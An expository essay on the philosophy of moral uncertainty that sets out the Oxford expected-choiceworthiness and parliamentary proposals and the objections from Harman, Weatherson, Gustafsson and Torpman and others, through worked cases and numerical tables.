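# Critics of the Oxford work on moral uncertainty: Harman, Weatherson, and Gustafsson and Torpman

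## What the Oxford authors proposed and what the critics deny

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are true. It differs from uncertainty about ordinary facts, and a person can have either without the other. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with two stories about a doctor called Susan. In the first, her patient has one of two illnesses, and she thinks each equally likely. One drug would cure the first illness but kill a patient who had the second, another would do the reverse, and a third would almost completely cure the patient in either case. Susan's uncertainty here is about a medical fact. In the second story, she has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. She knows exactly what the drug would do for each of them, but she does not know whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters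 as much as a human's or not at all. She again thinks the two possibilities equally likely, but no laboratory test could settle which is true.

In the first story it would be reckless of Susan to use anything but the third drug, even though she knows that one of the others would do better. From 2009 onwards a group of philosophers at Oxford developed a theory on which Susan should be cautious in the same way in the second story and split the vial. Elizabeth Harman of Princeton and Brian Weatherson of the University of Michigan disagree, because they think doubts about morality itself do not usually change what a person should do. Two Swedish philosophers, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, think that such doubts do matter but that the Oxford authors handle them wrongly.

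### The Oxford proposal

Bostrom (2009) published the first public sketch in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty*. He doubted that expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, could simply be applied to moral uncertainty. That theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Many moral theories do not require people always to maximise expected utility, and even those that do can differ in what they measure. An action might raise total happiness by 5 units while lowering average happiness by 2, and it is hard to see how to weigh one number against the other.

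*Moral uncertainty* instead proposed an imaginary parliament. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, the delegates bargain and vote, and one does what the parliament decides. To stop a theory with a bare majority from winning every vote, Bostrom had the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes always wins. Someone who was 90% confident in egoism and 10% confident in utilitarianism would then live mostly selfishly, but might give some income to a cause that utilitarians consider especially important. Bostrom called the model a kind of metaphor. He had first suggested it in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord, who set it out formally with Toby Newberry in *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (2021).

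William MacAskill's doctoral thesis, which Krister Bykvist supervised with John Broome, went back to the kind of calculation that Bostrom had doubted. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, works with two quantities. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. Choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for an option are, according to a given moral theory. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is then

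EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

where C(Tᵢ) is the agent's credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is how choiceworthy A is on that theory. In words: take each theory in turn, multiply the option's choiceworthiness by one's credence in the theory, and add up the results. The rule is to choose an option with the highest total. The 2020 book defends this as the default rule for cases where the necessary numbers exist.

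The book's figures for Susan's vial show how the rule works. Giving the whole vial to the human would bring the human to a welfare level of 50. Giving it all to the chimpanzee would bring the chimpanzee to 100. Splitting it would bring both to 49. If chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, the three options score 50, 0 and 49. If it counts in full, they score 50, 100 and 98. If Susan has a credence of one half in each view, giving the whole vial to either patient has an expected score of 50, and splitting it has an expected score of 73.5.

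Splitting the vial is second best on both views, so Susan is certain that it is slightly wrong. She therefore cannot think that she ought to do it, in the sense of "ought" that moral theories are about. The Oxford authors use the word "appropriate" instead. One option is more appropriate than another if and only if a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same options and beliefs would prefer it, and an option is appropriate if no alternative is more so. For MacAskill and colleagues, a conscientious agent tries to find out what is right, cares about doing it, and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones. Later in the book they use "appropriate" more loosely, for whatever status actions have under moral uncertainty, whether moral, rational or something else. They also leave open whether the relevant credences are those a person actually has or those she ought to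 have.

Their main argument for the rule is that moral uncertainty should be treated like any other uncertainty. Suppose Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she must not eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, a factual matter, or about what it takes to be a person, a moral one. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decisions, she might have reason to spend a lot of time and money finding out which kind she had, and MacAskill and colleagues find that bizarre.

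The argument is not decisive, because a critic can accept that the source of the doubt matters, as Weatherson (2014) does in *Running Risks Morally*. He holds that someone acts immorally by eating beef if they believe that killing is wrong because it destroys a soul and think there is a real chance that cows have souls. But he denies that someone acts immorally by eating beef if they know all the facts about cows and merely give some credence to the claim that eating them is wrong.

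### A case with numbers

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, presents the dispute through a schematic case. An agent, B, is 90% confident that an act is obligatory and that failing to do it would be a minor wrong, and 10% confident that the act is deeply wrong. Harman attaches no figures to the wrongs, but adding illustrative ones shows what the Oxford rule implies.

| | Theory 1 (credence 0.9) | Theory 2 (credence 0.1) | Expected choiceworthiness |
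|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | −100 | −10 |
| Refrain | −1 | 0 | −0.9 |

Acting scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−100) = −10. Refraining scores 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.9. Under the rule, B should refrain, despite being 90% sure that the act is obligatory. Harman compares this reasoning to buying fire insurance, where the small chance of a fire makes the premium reasonable even though homeowners do not believe that their houses will burn down. She uses the name "Uncertaintism" for the view that an agent's moral credences help to settle how the agent should act.

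The answer depends heavily on the figure of −100. With these credences, refraining has the higher expected score only if more than nine times as much is at stake on theory 2 as on theory 1. Dividing theory 2's numbers by 20 changes its score for acting from −100 to −5. Theory 2 still ranks the two options the same way, and on the scale the Oxford rule uses, multiplying all of a theory's numbers by the same positive amount does not change what the theory means. But acting now has an expected score of −0.5, against −0.9 for refraining, so B should act.

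So the sum presupposes an intertheoretic comparison, which compares how much is at stake on one moral theory with how much is at stake on another. In Susan's case the comparison is easy, because both views value human welfare and can share a scale. Harman gives a harder example, in which a person could push someone in front of a train to stop it from hitting five others. A utilitarian thinks pushing is obligatory, while a Kantian thinks it is wrong. It is not obvious how anyone would find out whether letting the five die is as bad on the utilitarian's theory as killing the one is on the Kantian's.

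The Oxford authors know about this problem. They apply the rule only where such comparisons make sense, and argue that they often do. Where theories only rank options or share no common scale, the authors use methods modelled on voting. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, it is unclear how, if at all, to extend expected utility theory to uncertainty about morality itself. Gustafsson and Torpman argue against the comparisons. Harman thinks the puzzle is unimportant because she thinks Uncertaintism is false.

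### Two senses of "should"

Harman distinguishes two senses of "should" to clarify what is in dispute. Anne's husband is dying, and she gives him what she has every reason to believe is the cure, but it is poison. In the objective sense, which depends on what the world is like regardless of what anyone believes, Anne does something she should not do, because she poisons him. In the subjective sense, which depends on someone's state of mind, she does just what she should, because she gives him what she reasonably takes to be the cure.

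Harman and the Oxford authors agree that beliefs about ordinary facts affect what a person subjectively should do, but they disagree about whether moral beliefs do too. Harman illustrates the difference with another example. John's sixteen-year-old daughter wants the morning-after pill. John has a morning-after pill and an aspirin, but he mistakes each for the other. He is also sure that giving his daughter the morning-after pill would be wrong. Objectively, John should give her the pill he thinks is the aspirin. Relative to his factual beliefs alone, he should give her the other one. An Uncertaintist would add that, relative to all his beliefs, including his moral ones, he should give her neither.

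The Oxford authors need this last kind of "should", and Harman denies that it works as they suppose. On her view, Actualism, what people subjectively should do usually depends on their non-moral beliefs and on the true morality, not on their moral beliefs.

Harman and Weatherson both reject the assumption that a person's moral credences normally help to determine how she should act. Harman presents Actualism as an answer to the same question that Uncertaintists ask, namely how a person should act given everything she believes. Weatherson defends normative externalism, the view that the most important norms hold whatever the agent believes or has evidence for about them. Gustafsson and Torpman broadly accept the Oxford question but reject the Oxford answer.

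Both critics also rely on a distinction between two ways of caring about morality. A person with *de re* moral concern cares about the things that in fact matter morally, such as keeping promises or a child's safety. A person with *de dicto* moral concern cares about doing right, whatever that turns out to be. Harman thinks wrongdoers are to blame for lacking *de re* concern, and Weatherson regards *de dicto* concern as a fetish.

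### Who was answering whom

Harman and Weatherson wrote these papers mainly against people other than Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill. Harman names Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli as Uncertaintists and adapts her argument to cover Ted Lockhart, Alexander Guerrero and Dan Moller. Weatherson discusses Lockhart, Sepielli, Guerrero and Moller. Neither paper discusses the work of Bostrom, Ord or MacAskill, so one has to show that the objections apply to it.

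The critics attack several different positions. As Weatherson reads them, Lockhart advises people to do what is most probably permissible, and Sepielli advises them to maximise expected moral value. On Harman's reading, Guerrero and Moller make a narrower claim that, at least when killing is at issue, one should avoid an act that may well be wrong if the alternative is definitely permissible. The Oxford rule is closest to Sepielli's, so objections to his view need the least adjustment to apply to it.

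Weatherson's main target is the argument that one should take a morally safe option whenever the alternative might be wrong. Oxford philosophers did argue this way. *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012), a post on an Oxford University blog, argues that killing animals for food may be about as wrong as murder and has no comparable moral benefit, so one ought not to do it. But the Oxford theory covers much more than this kind of case. Neither B nor Susan has an option that is certainly innocent, so refuting the argument from safe options would not by itself show that the theory is wrong about them. Weatherson's stated position does cover their cases, since he holds that people never need to take moral risk into account. The Oxford authors have become more cautious. The 2020 book has a chapter with the same title as the blog post, and its authors consider earlier applications of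 moral uncertainty to practical ethics simplistic.

Harman takes Uncertaintists to be making a moral claim, one that would apply to B even if B did not care about morality at all. MacAskill had already noticed that Lockhart, Ross and Sepielli treat the norms for moral uncertainty as norms of rationality, while Harman and Weatherson treat them as moral norms, so the two sides seem to be talking past one another. The Oxford authors could also reply that their norms are norms of rationality, since they define "appropriate" by what a rational and conscientious agent would prefer.

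MacAskill and colleagues do not rely on it entirely, however. They hold that people are open to moral criticism if they know the relevant facts and still do what they think is very likely wrong when a safe option is available. They also suggest that acting appropriately is acting as someone with a particular virtue would, which gives them a kind of moral "ought". To that extent, they make the sort of claim that Harman attacks. In his thesis, MacAskill chose not to argue at length that there are norms for moral uncertainty, but the first chapter of the 2020 book replies to Harman and Weatherson by name.

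*In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman 2014) defends the rule that one may do what the moral theory one finds most credible permits. Gustafsson and Torpman respond directly to an unpublished paper by Ord and Bostrom and to a thesis that MacAskill wrote in 2010 under his earlier name, William Crouch. According to MacAskill and colleagues, Gustafsson and Torpman made all their revisions to the rule in response to criticisms that the Oxford authors had raised in unpublished work or in discussion.

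## Harman's argument from blame

Harman begins with people who have no moral doubts. If a person's moral credences help determine how she should act, then someone with a credence of 1 in a moral theory should do what that theory requires, however bad the theory is. The Oxford formula has this result because it gives every other theory a weight of zero.

The argument also needs a link between "should" and blame. Harman holds that people are blameworthy for an action only if they subjectively should not have done it. Anne, who poisons her husband with what she takes to be the cure, is blameless for that reason. If she did not bother to look at the bottle, she may be to blame for her carelessness and for the death it caused, but that is different from blaming her for giving him the drink. The whole argument then runs as follows:

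1. If Uncertaintism is true, a person who is certain of a false moral view subjectively should do what that view requires.
2. People are blameworthy for an action only if they subjectively should not have done it.
3. So if Uncertaintism is true, people who do wrong because they are certain of a false moral view are blameless for what they do.
4. But certainty in a false moral view does not excuse wrongdoing.
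5. So Uncertaintism is false.

Harman treats step 4 as the controversial one, and tries to make it plausible rather than to prove it.

Geyer (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability*, rejects Harman's argument but shows that it cannot be answered by saying that a theory of moral uncertainty need not cover people who are certain. Suppose someone is torn between several false theories that all rank the same terrible act above every alternative. Any view on which moral credences matter will then recommend the act, even though the person is uncertain which theory is true.

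### Three versions of B

According to Actualism, B's credences alone don't settle what B should do, because they don't specify what the act is. Harman fills in the story in several ways.

Barbara is a police officer with poor aim who has promised her superior that she will practise today. She is 90% sure that the shooting range is empty, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, having already taught her twin brother. A conservative speaker has made him 10% confident that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong, without changing any of his factual beliefs about women. Bernard is a slaveholder in the United States in the early 1800s. He is 90% sure that he ought to beat his slaves when they disobey, but abolitionist speeches have left him 10% sure that this is deeply wrong.

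| | Uncertaintism | Actualism | The Actualist's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbara | She should not shoot | She should not shoot | She knows that she might kill someone |
| Bob | He should not teach Sue, if the conservative view makes it wrong enough | He should teach Sue | He knows that refusing would mean breaking a promise and treating his daughter worse than his son because she is female |
| Bernard | He should not beat his slaves | He should not beat his slaves | He knows that he would be beating captive people who work for him without pay |

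Harman thinks that much of Uncertaintism's appeal comes from cases like Bernard's. It seems obvious that he should not take the risk. But Actualism implies the same thing, whether or not he has doubts. Uncertaintism implies that if Bernard had never doubted slavery, he should carry on with the beatings.

The two views differ only on Bob's case. Given his credences, the Oxford rule favours refusing if the stakes on the conservative view are more than nine times those on the liberal one. Harman thinks that Bob would be blameworthy for refusing and that Sue could reasonably resent him, even if she knew he was trying to avoid a moral risk. But Harman accepts that whether this seems plausible depends partly on whether one thinks false moral views excuse. Bob's case therefore illustrates why step 4 matters but gives it little independent support.

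Actualism does let moral opinions count as evidence about ordinary facts. Suppose an adviser tells Betsy that pressing a button is probably required but has a 10% chance of being gravely wrong. Both of them have sound moral views, so Betsy can infer that the button might kill or injure someone, and she should not press it. The result is odder in another of Harman's examples, where an oracle tells Arthur, who has bad moral views, that he is morally required to press a button. Arthur concludes from those views that the button must do one of several things that are in fact wrong. Actualism implies that he should not press it, even though the oracle is right, and that he would apparently be blameworthy if he did. Harman admits that this might seem bizarre, but thinks it less strange if Arthur is also to blame for his moral views.

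### Whether false moral belief excuses

Harman's main evidence for step 4 is two examples of killers. Max works for a Mafia family and kills innocent people when its financial interests require it. Gail belongs to a gang and kills a member of a neighbouring gang in revenge for a killing that her victim had nothing to do with. Both sincerely believe that loyalty obliges them to kill, and would be ashamed if they failed. Harman considers both paradigm cases of blameworthy people, because they know that they are killing innocent people.

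Someone might object that if Anne's ignorance excuses her, Max's should excuse him. Harman replies that two principles could explain why Anne is blameless. The first is that people are blameworthy only if they know about the features that make their action wrong. The second adds that they must also know that those features make it wrong. Anne does not know that the drink is poison, so she is blameless under both principles, but Max is blameless only under the second. Anne's case therefore gives no reason to accept the second. This removes one argument for excusing Max but does not show that he is to blame, so a lot still depends on how one reacts to his case.

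Harman thinks Max is to blame because he lacks *de re* concern, meaning that he does not care enough about the lives of the people he kills. His moral belief shows the same failure, since Harman thinks that believing an act wrong because of the harm it does is a way of caring about that harm. Max is therefore to blame for both the belief and the killing. Harman grants that it would be strange to blame him for the killing if his belief were blameless.

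An opponent could say that Max is to blame only for how he came to hold his belief, perhaps without thinking seriously about morality or listening to people who disagreed with him. Harman answers that this understates his guilt, because it treats him as careless about his opinions rather than as someone who knowingly killed innocent people. A person can also think about morality as much as most people do, take the arguments seriously and still get it badly wrong. If Max had done this, he might have concluded that other people had fallen for a feeble morality that neglects loyalty, and Harman thinks he would still be to blame.

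Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman defend views on which moral ignorance can excuse. Harman's *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011) sets out Rosen's version. Suppose a man does wrong but does not believe that he ought to be doing something else. In Rosen's view, he is to blame only if the act results from an earlier one that he fully believed he should not do. Rosen adds that we never know when such a lapse has occurred, so his view leads to a general scepticism about blame. An Uncertaintist could accept all this and reject step 4, but would then have to say that Max is not to blame for his killings unless some earlier lapse led to them. Harman says that Uncertaintists have not acknowledged this commitment.

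Geyer thinks our reactions to Max and Gail depend on the assumption that their beliefs are unjustified. Geyer is much less inclined to blame them if they grew up among people who approved of such killings and every authority they could consult agreed. Geyer also describes Glinda, who has a mistaken but justified view about whether abortion is wrong. In one version, abortion is not wrong, but she is confident that it is and refuses one despite a high risk that she will die and leave her other children without a mother. Geyer expects most people not to blame her.

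Geyer's example of Glinda is persuasive, but it does not rescue the simplest form of Uncertaintism. If that view implies that certainty always excuses, then one case like Max's, in which someone is certain but still blameworthy, is enough to refute it. Geyer's example supports a narrower view, on which only justified moral beliefs count.

### Justified beliefs

Harman considers two versions of this narrower view. In the first, people should follow only their justified moral beliefs and credences. In the second, they should follow the moral beliefs and credences they would be justified in having, whether or not they have them. Accepting either version means giving up one reason for being an Uncertaintist, namely that people cannot do better than act on the beliefs they have.

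More importantly, Harman thinks that the argument from blame also works against the revised views. These views imply that people are excused for acting on a false moral view if they are justified in being certain of it. But if we can be justified in believing what people we trust tell us about morality, Max could be justified too, and Harman thinks he would still be blameworthy. A belief can also be both justified and blameworthy. Suppose a woman has just enough evidence to be justified in believing that her brother committed a serious crime. She arguably owes it to him to withhold judgement, and wrongs him if she does not.

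This reply requires that someone could be justified in being certain of a view like Max's. Harman has suggested elsewhere that this may be impossible, and grants that it is possible here only because defenders of the revised views are likely to believe it is. If it is impossible, the revised views do not excuse Max, and he is not a counterexample to them.

Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, gives a reply of this kind, saying that what people should do depends on epistemic probabilities rather than on their credences. An epistemic probability is what people talk about when they express a credence, as in "there's a slight chance that this is wrong". Someone's credence in a claim can differ from its epistemic probability, just as someone can believe that it is raining when it is not. Bob's credence in the conservative view is 0.1, but Sepielli puts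 its epistemic probability at about zero, so he does not have to say that Bob is right to refuse. He also suggests that a belief excuses to the extent that what it treats as valuable probably is valuable. A person who accepts a complicated theory with a hidden inconsistency may be excused because the failure is one of cleverness, whereas Bob's failure is one of character.

Sepielli says that his figure of zero expresses his own credence. If Bob used the same rule, he would put the probability at 0.1 and might well refuse. So the reply lets an observer reach the right verdict on Bob, but leaves Bob with the same advice as before. This is a problem because Sepielli wants a theory that people can act on when they are unsure.

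### Whether moral facts are easier to find out

Brian Hedden also doubts the need for a "should" that depends on moral credences. In *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016), he asks why philosophers introduced a subjective "should" and finds three reasons: people often have no access to the facts that determine what they objectively should do, they need something to guide them, and non-culpable ignorance of ordinary facts usually excuses them. He then asks whether the same reasons apply to ignorance about morality.

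Hedden points out that fundamental moral truths may be a priori, or knowable by reasoning alone. If so, everyone has access to them in principle. Anne could not have discovered by reflection that her husband's medicine was poison, but Max could in principle have reasoned his way to the truth about killing. It is therefore less natural to excuse Max on the ground that he could not have known the truth. Hedden does not claim to have shown that moral truths are a priori, and he does not think it follows that everyone who gets them wrong is to blame.

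Being able to work something out in principle may not make much difference to what one should do. An engineer may be unable to finish a difficult calculation before a bridge has to open. The answer is a priori, but it would still be reckless to ignore the chance that the bridge is too weak. If the engineer should leave a margin for error, then the fact that moral truths are a priori does not by itself show that moral caution is pointless.

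Hedden is also less sure than Harman that moral ignorance never excuses. Nobody is inclined to excuse Hitler because of his moral beliefs, but Hedden finds smaller mistakes harder to judge. Vegetarians, for example, are not usually angry with friends who eat meat. This could mean that the friends are not to blame, or only that people are reluctant to condemn what they can easily imagine doing themselves.

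Hedden therefore has a second defence. A brutal childhood can reduce a man's blame for a violent act without making it true in any sense that he ought to have committed it. Similarly, moral ignorance might excuse people without there being a special "should" that depends on their moral beliefs. If so, Rosen and Zimmerman could be right about blame even if Uncertaintism is false, although Harman's own argument against it would then fail.

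### Mary and the charge of being uninteresting

Some Uncertaintists think there is no real disagreement here. They can accept that Bob should teach Sue to drive given his factual beliefs, and add that he should not given all his beliefs. Harman replies that we can take account of everything Bob believes and still conclude that his moral beliefs make no difference to what he should do.

To show that this is possible, Harman turns from action to belief. Mary mistakenly thinks that a bad way of reasoning is good. She sees that it would lead her to believe a claim, P, that her evidence does not support. Harman says that Mary should not believe P, even taking into account that she trusts the reasoning. So it is not always true that people should, all things considered, do or believe whatever their own principles imply.

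This does not show that beliefs about good reasoning are irrelevant. In another example, George reasons well, but someone he respects has given him a 10% credence that his reasoning is bad. Harman finds it plausible that George should be a little less confident in his conclusion. The two examples fit a compromise on which people's views about how to think or act have some influence on what they should do but do not settle it. Actualism goes further, holding that moral beliefs usually have no influence at all.

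An Uncertaintist could also reply to the argument from blame that the relevant "should" takes account of only moral beliefs, not beliefs about ordinary facts. Harman accepts that there may be such a "should", but does not think that it matters. Suppose Nora knows that scientists agree that the earth is older than 6,000 years, and also knows that a man called Tom says it is only 6,000 years old. If we ignore what she knows about the scientists, we can say that she should agree with Tom, but this is of no interest. Harman therefore thinks that Uncertaintists face a dilemma. If their "should" takes account of everything a person believes, their view excuses people like Max, and if it does not, their claim is uninteresting.

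Sepielli replies that Nora's "should" is uninteresting because it depends on an arbitrary piece of her evidence. It is like telling someone to get a tattoo after counting only the reasons in favour. He thinks the Uncertaintist "should", which depends on moral probabilities, is useful to someone who wants to do what she has most reason to do but does not know what that is. She can only make her best try, and this "should" picks out what that is. Actualism cannot do this, because its answer depends on the moral question she is unsure about. Sepielli also suspects that critics of Uncertaintism weigh the probabilities themselves when they are unsure about a serious moral question.

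Sepielli thinks that, for Mary, believing P is irrational relative to her starting beliefs but rational relative to her view about what those beliefs support. He does not think there is an overall answer. He treats action the same way. By one standard, what people subjectively should do depends on the true moral theory and the probabilities of ordinary facts. By another, it depends on the probabilities of moral theories. He argues that people never experience a conflict between these standards, because those who are certain of a moral theory simply do what it requires, and those who are uncertain can only use the second standard.

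This is a good defence of the claim that the Uncertaintist "should" is useful. But Sepielli also concedes a lot, since his first standard is the Actualist one. And even if Bob never notices a conflict between the two standards, Sue can see that her father is sincerely trying to do right and also that he is treating her badly.

### Whether "appropriate" escapes the argument

The Oxford authors may be able to avoid the dilemma by treating "appropriate" as a standard of rationality. They develop such an account, based on what a rational and conscientious agent would prefer, but they present it as only one option and use the term as a neutral label that also allows moral readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the difference between moral and rational standards is especially relevant to moral uncertainty. Geyer points out that step 3 follows only if "should" and "blameworthy"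 belong to the same domain. A burglar who waits until the house is empty acts rationally, given what he wants, but this does not excuse the burglary. If Uncertaintism is about rationality, it can imply that killing is rational for Max, given his beliefs and his wish to do right, without implying that he is blameless. Geyer concludes that Harman's argument works only against a small group of views that nobody defends.

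This seems right about the argument from blame. The comparison with Nora is not much of an objection either, because working out what is appropriate does not involve ignoring the agent's factual beliefs. Geyer thinks Harman is right to call the view she has in mind uninteresting, but adds that Harman does not direct this charge at the rational reading.

Mary's case is harder to set aside because it was about rationality from the start. If being rational means responding correctly to the reasons one has, then Mary should not believe P, and someone with bad moral views may be no more rational for acting on them. The Oxford authors need a different idea of rationality, on which being rational means acting in a way that fits one's own beliefs and aims. Tarsney (2017) defends a version of this idea in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, arguing that what it is rational for people to do derives from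 their beliefs about how valuable or choiceworthy their options are. On that view moral beliefs clearly matter to rationality, and Mary's case shows only that she reasons badly by another standard.

The argument from blame therefore does not refute a theory that uses "appropriate" in a purely rational sense, but such a theory is more modest than it may first seem. It could be appropriate in this sense for Bob to refuse to teach Sue to drive even though he wrongs her and she is right to resent it. Bob could use the theory to act consistently with his moral doubts, but it would leave open whether he is treating his daughter as he morally should.

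Susan knowingly does something slightly wrong by splitting the drug between her two patients. The Oxford authors think that she has a valid excuse and even deserves praise, because she has tried hard to find out what is right and is avoiding the risk of a much more serious wrong. They agree with Harman that certainty alone does not excuse, and give Hitler as an example. But they reject the idea that Susan is at fault for failing to care about what really matters. If she has done her best to identify it and failed, they think she has done all that anyone can expect.

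This is plausible for Susan, whose doubt about chimpanzees is reasonable and who does little harm whatever the truth is. It is much less plausible for Max if he has thought about morality as hard as she has and still believes he must kill for his family. By the Oxford authors' standard he too has done all that anyone can expect, so it is hard to see how they could blame him for the killings. They could avoid this result by adding that some moral errors are inexcusable however carefully a person has thought, but that would concede step 4 of Harman's argument. They could also adopt the purely rational reading of "appropriate" and draw no conclusions from it about who deserves blame.

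## Weatherson on moral fetishism and the regress of rules

Weatherson begins with two people who are almost certain of something true, unlike Harman, whose argument begins with people who are certain of something false. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle of what she thinks is sweetening syrup. Then she remembers that she had arsenic in a similar bottle last week. She is fairly sure she threw it out, and the bottle does contain syrup. Martha is deciding between steak and tofu. She prefers steak, and after reading the biology and the philosophy she has concluded that eating it is not wrong. She still has some doubts, but in the story her conclusion is correct.

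Both women have an option they know is innocent, since Carla can leave out the syrup and Martha can order the tofu. Weatherson thinks that Carla would do something seriously wrong by adding the syrup, but that Martha would do nothing wrong by ordering the steak. He stipulates that Martha's belief is true, so that she could only be doing wrong by being reckless. He admits that his view is not particularly intuitive.

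### The "Might" Argument

The reasoning that Weatherson rejects runs as follows:

1. Eating the steak might be wrong.
2. Eating the tofu is definitely permissible.
3. (Missing premise)
4. So Martha should not eat the steak.

He calls this the "Might" Argument and compares it to Pascal's Wager. People can reject the argument and still accept another case for vegetarianism, just as they can reject the wager without rejecting God. The argument also does not support banning meat, because a ban would carry its own moral risk by interfering with people's liberty.

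The simplest way to fill the gap is a principle Weatherson calls ProbWrong, on which it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when the other is definitely permissible. Suppose Martha is sure that ProbWrong is true, and knows that she has some doubt about whether eating steak is permissible but none about tofu. She can then deduce that eating the steak is wrong, so she should be certain that it is wrong rather than fairly sure that it is permissible. Although ProbWrong is meant to help people who are unsure, someone who accepts it can avoid contradiction in cases like this only by being certain that steak is permissible or certain that it is not.

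The contradiction arises because "wrong" appears both in the doubt and in the conclusion. Lockhart avoids it by concluding that the risky option is irrational. Weatherson does not go through such alternatives one by one, since a new one could always replace the last. He suspects their appeal comes from ProbWrong, and thinks the comparison with Carla makes people look for a principle in the first place.

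The objection to ProbWrong does not affect the Oxford rule, because that rule determines which options are appropriate, not which are wrong. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, also rejects the "Might" Argument, even though he is an Uncertaintist. In his view, we can conclude nothing from the bare possibility that an act is wrong until we know how wrong it might be and what reasons favour it.

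MacAskill and colleagues describe a case without these complications. Jane would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally. She finds it plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but also plausible that it does. The risotto is better on one view and no worse on the other, so MacAskill and colleagues think choosing the foie gras would be inappropriate. Jane gives up nothing by being cautious, which makes this a harder case for Weatherson than Martha's.

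### Bruce and the art gallery

Weatherson replies to the comparison with Carla by offering another. Ricky is baking a cake for himself and has the same doubt about his syrup as Carla has about hers. It would be irrational for him to use it. Bruce is choosing between an art gallery and an evening of video games with friends. He knows he would enjoy the games more and would learn nothing significant at the gallery, but he gives a little credence to John Stuart Mill's view that "higher" pleasures such as art contribute more to a person's welfare than "lower" ones. In the story this view is false. Bruce plays the games, and Weatherson thinks this is rational.

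| | Unsure about an ordinary fact | Unsure about what has value |
|---|---|---|
| Own welfare at stake | Ricky | Bruce |
| Morality at stake | Carla | Martha |

Bruce's only reason to visit the gallery would be that it might increase his welfare, whatever welfare turns out to be. Weatherson finds something perverse in this, because sensible people want health, happiness and friendship, not a good life as such. It is irrational to risk those things for no gain, but it does not follow that it is irrational to risk anything that might be part of welfare.

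He thinks Martha is in the same position. She does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, and in the story she has no need to. She could turn down the steak only out of *de dicto* concern, a wish to avoid doing wrong as such. Weatherson agrees with the philosopher Michael Smith, who argued in a different debate that such concern is a fetish. A good person dives into a river because a child is drowning, without also needing to think that rescuing children is right.

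An example from Moller seems to support caution. Frank, the dean of a medical school, has to choose between two research plans, one of which would give him slightly less paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee think the other plan is permissible, but four think the plan with less paperwork would be a moral catastrophe. Weatherson agrees that Frank should not choose that plan just to avoid the paperwork. But he suggests that the four may know something about its effects that Frank does not, in which case Frank would be taking an ordinary risk by choosing it, like Carla.

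Weatherson then changes the example so that everyone agrees about the effects of both plans. They also agree that the easier plan violates Kant's categorical imperative but passes every other moral test. The four objectors oppose it only because they are Kantians. Weatherson thinks Frank can now ignore them, because a good person would not care what the latest journal articles said about Kant.

This is persuasive, but perhaps only because the disagreement is so abstract. Suppose the four thought that the plan paid too little attention to patients' consent, and Frank was unsure how much consent matters when the research could save lives. Their opinion would then seem relevant even if he knew all the facts. Tarsney makes a similar complaint about Weatherson's example of Bob, who skips a gallery because he doesn't enjoy art. Hardly anyone believes that looking at paintings without enjoying them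 makes a life go better, so it is hard to imagine being reasonably unsure about it. Tarsney suggests considering instead whether well-being depends on how people feel from moment to moment or on how satisfied they are with their lives. Someone who took both possibilities into account when choosing a career would not seem perverse.

### What Weatherson concedes

Weatherson accepts that people can reasonably avoid an act because it might be cowardly or free-riding. He objects only to treating wrongness itself as an additional reason. He thinks the risk of cowardice or free-riding is often easy to outweigh. Eating meat without killing the animal oneself may be cowardly, for example, but he does not think that would be a terrible vice. Still, he no longer claims to have an answer to Guerrero's case for vegetarianism if it relies on such risks. He also has no objection to arguments from the chance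 that cows have souls, which he treats as uncertainty about a fact.

Acts of conscience are harder for Weatherson to explain. People sometimes make great sacrifices and say they did so because it was the right thing to do, and we often admire them for it. He has to say that they act out of concern for something more specific, such as justice or a promise, even if they cannot say what it is. He admits that they would not describe their own motives this way.

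Weatherson calls people hypocrites if they are almost sure that eating meat is wrong but do it anyway, even if it turns out to be permissible. Martha is not a hypocrite, in his view, because a small doubt need not change what a person values. Annie, for example, might get weak evidence that her brother has done something horrible and still value their relationship as much as before. But as Tarsney points out, if people have reason to avoid hypocrisy, their moral beliefs affect what they should do. Weatherson would then have to explain why a firm moral belief matters when a serious doubt does not.

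The concession about cowardice may weaken Weatherson's position even more. Sepielli notes that many specific moral concepts are much weightier than cowardice. Martha might refuse the steak because eating it could be something close to murder, which is not easy to outweigh. Weatherson could say that a concern about murder is really a concern about wrongness, since murder is wrong by definition. But calling an act cowardly also implies that there is a reason against it, so it is unclear how he could allow a concern about cowardice and exclude one about murder. If he allows both, people can redescribe many of their moral doubts in terms that he accepts.

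### Whether moral caution needs a bad motive

Sepielli also denies that Martha has to care about rightness as such. If she has some credence that the cow's suffering matters, she may simply be somewhat motivated to avoid causing it. People drive to a shop they think might be open without believing that it is. If asked why she refused the steak, Martha would probably say that eating it might be wrong, but Sepielli thinks this is because mentioning only the cow would suggest that she was sure its interests mattered. According to Sepielli, Smith himself later held that the strength of a person's moral motivation depends partly on how confident they are, and did not consider this fetishistic.

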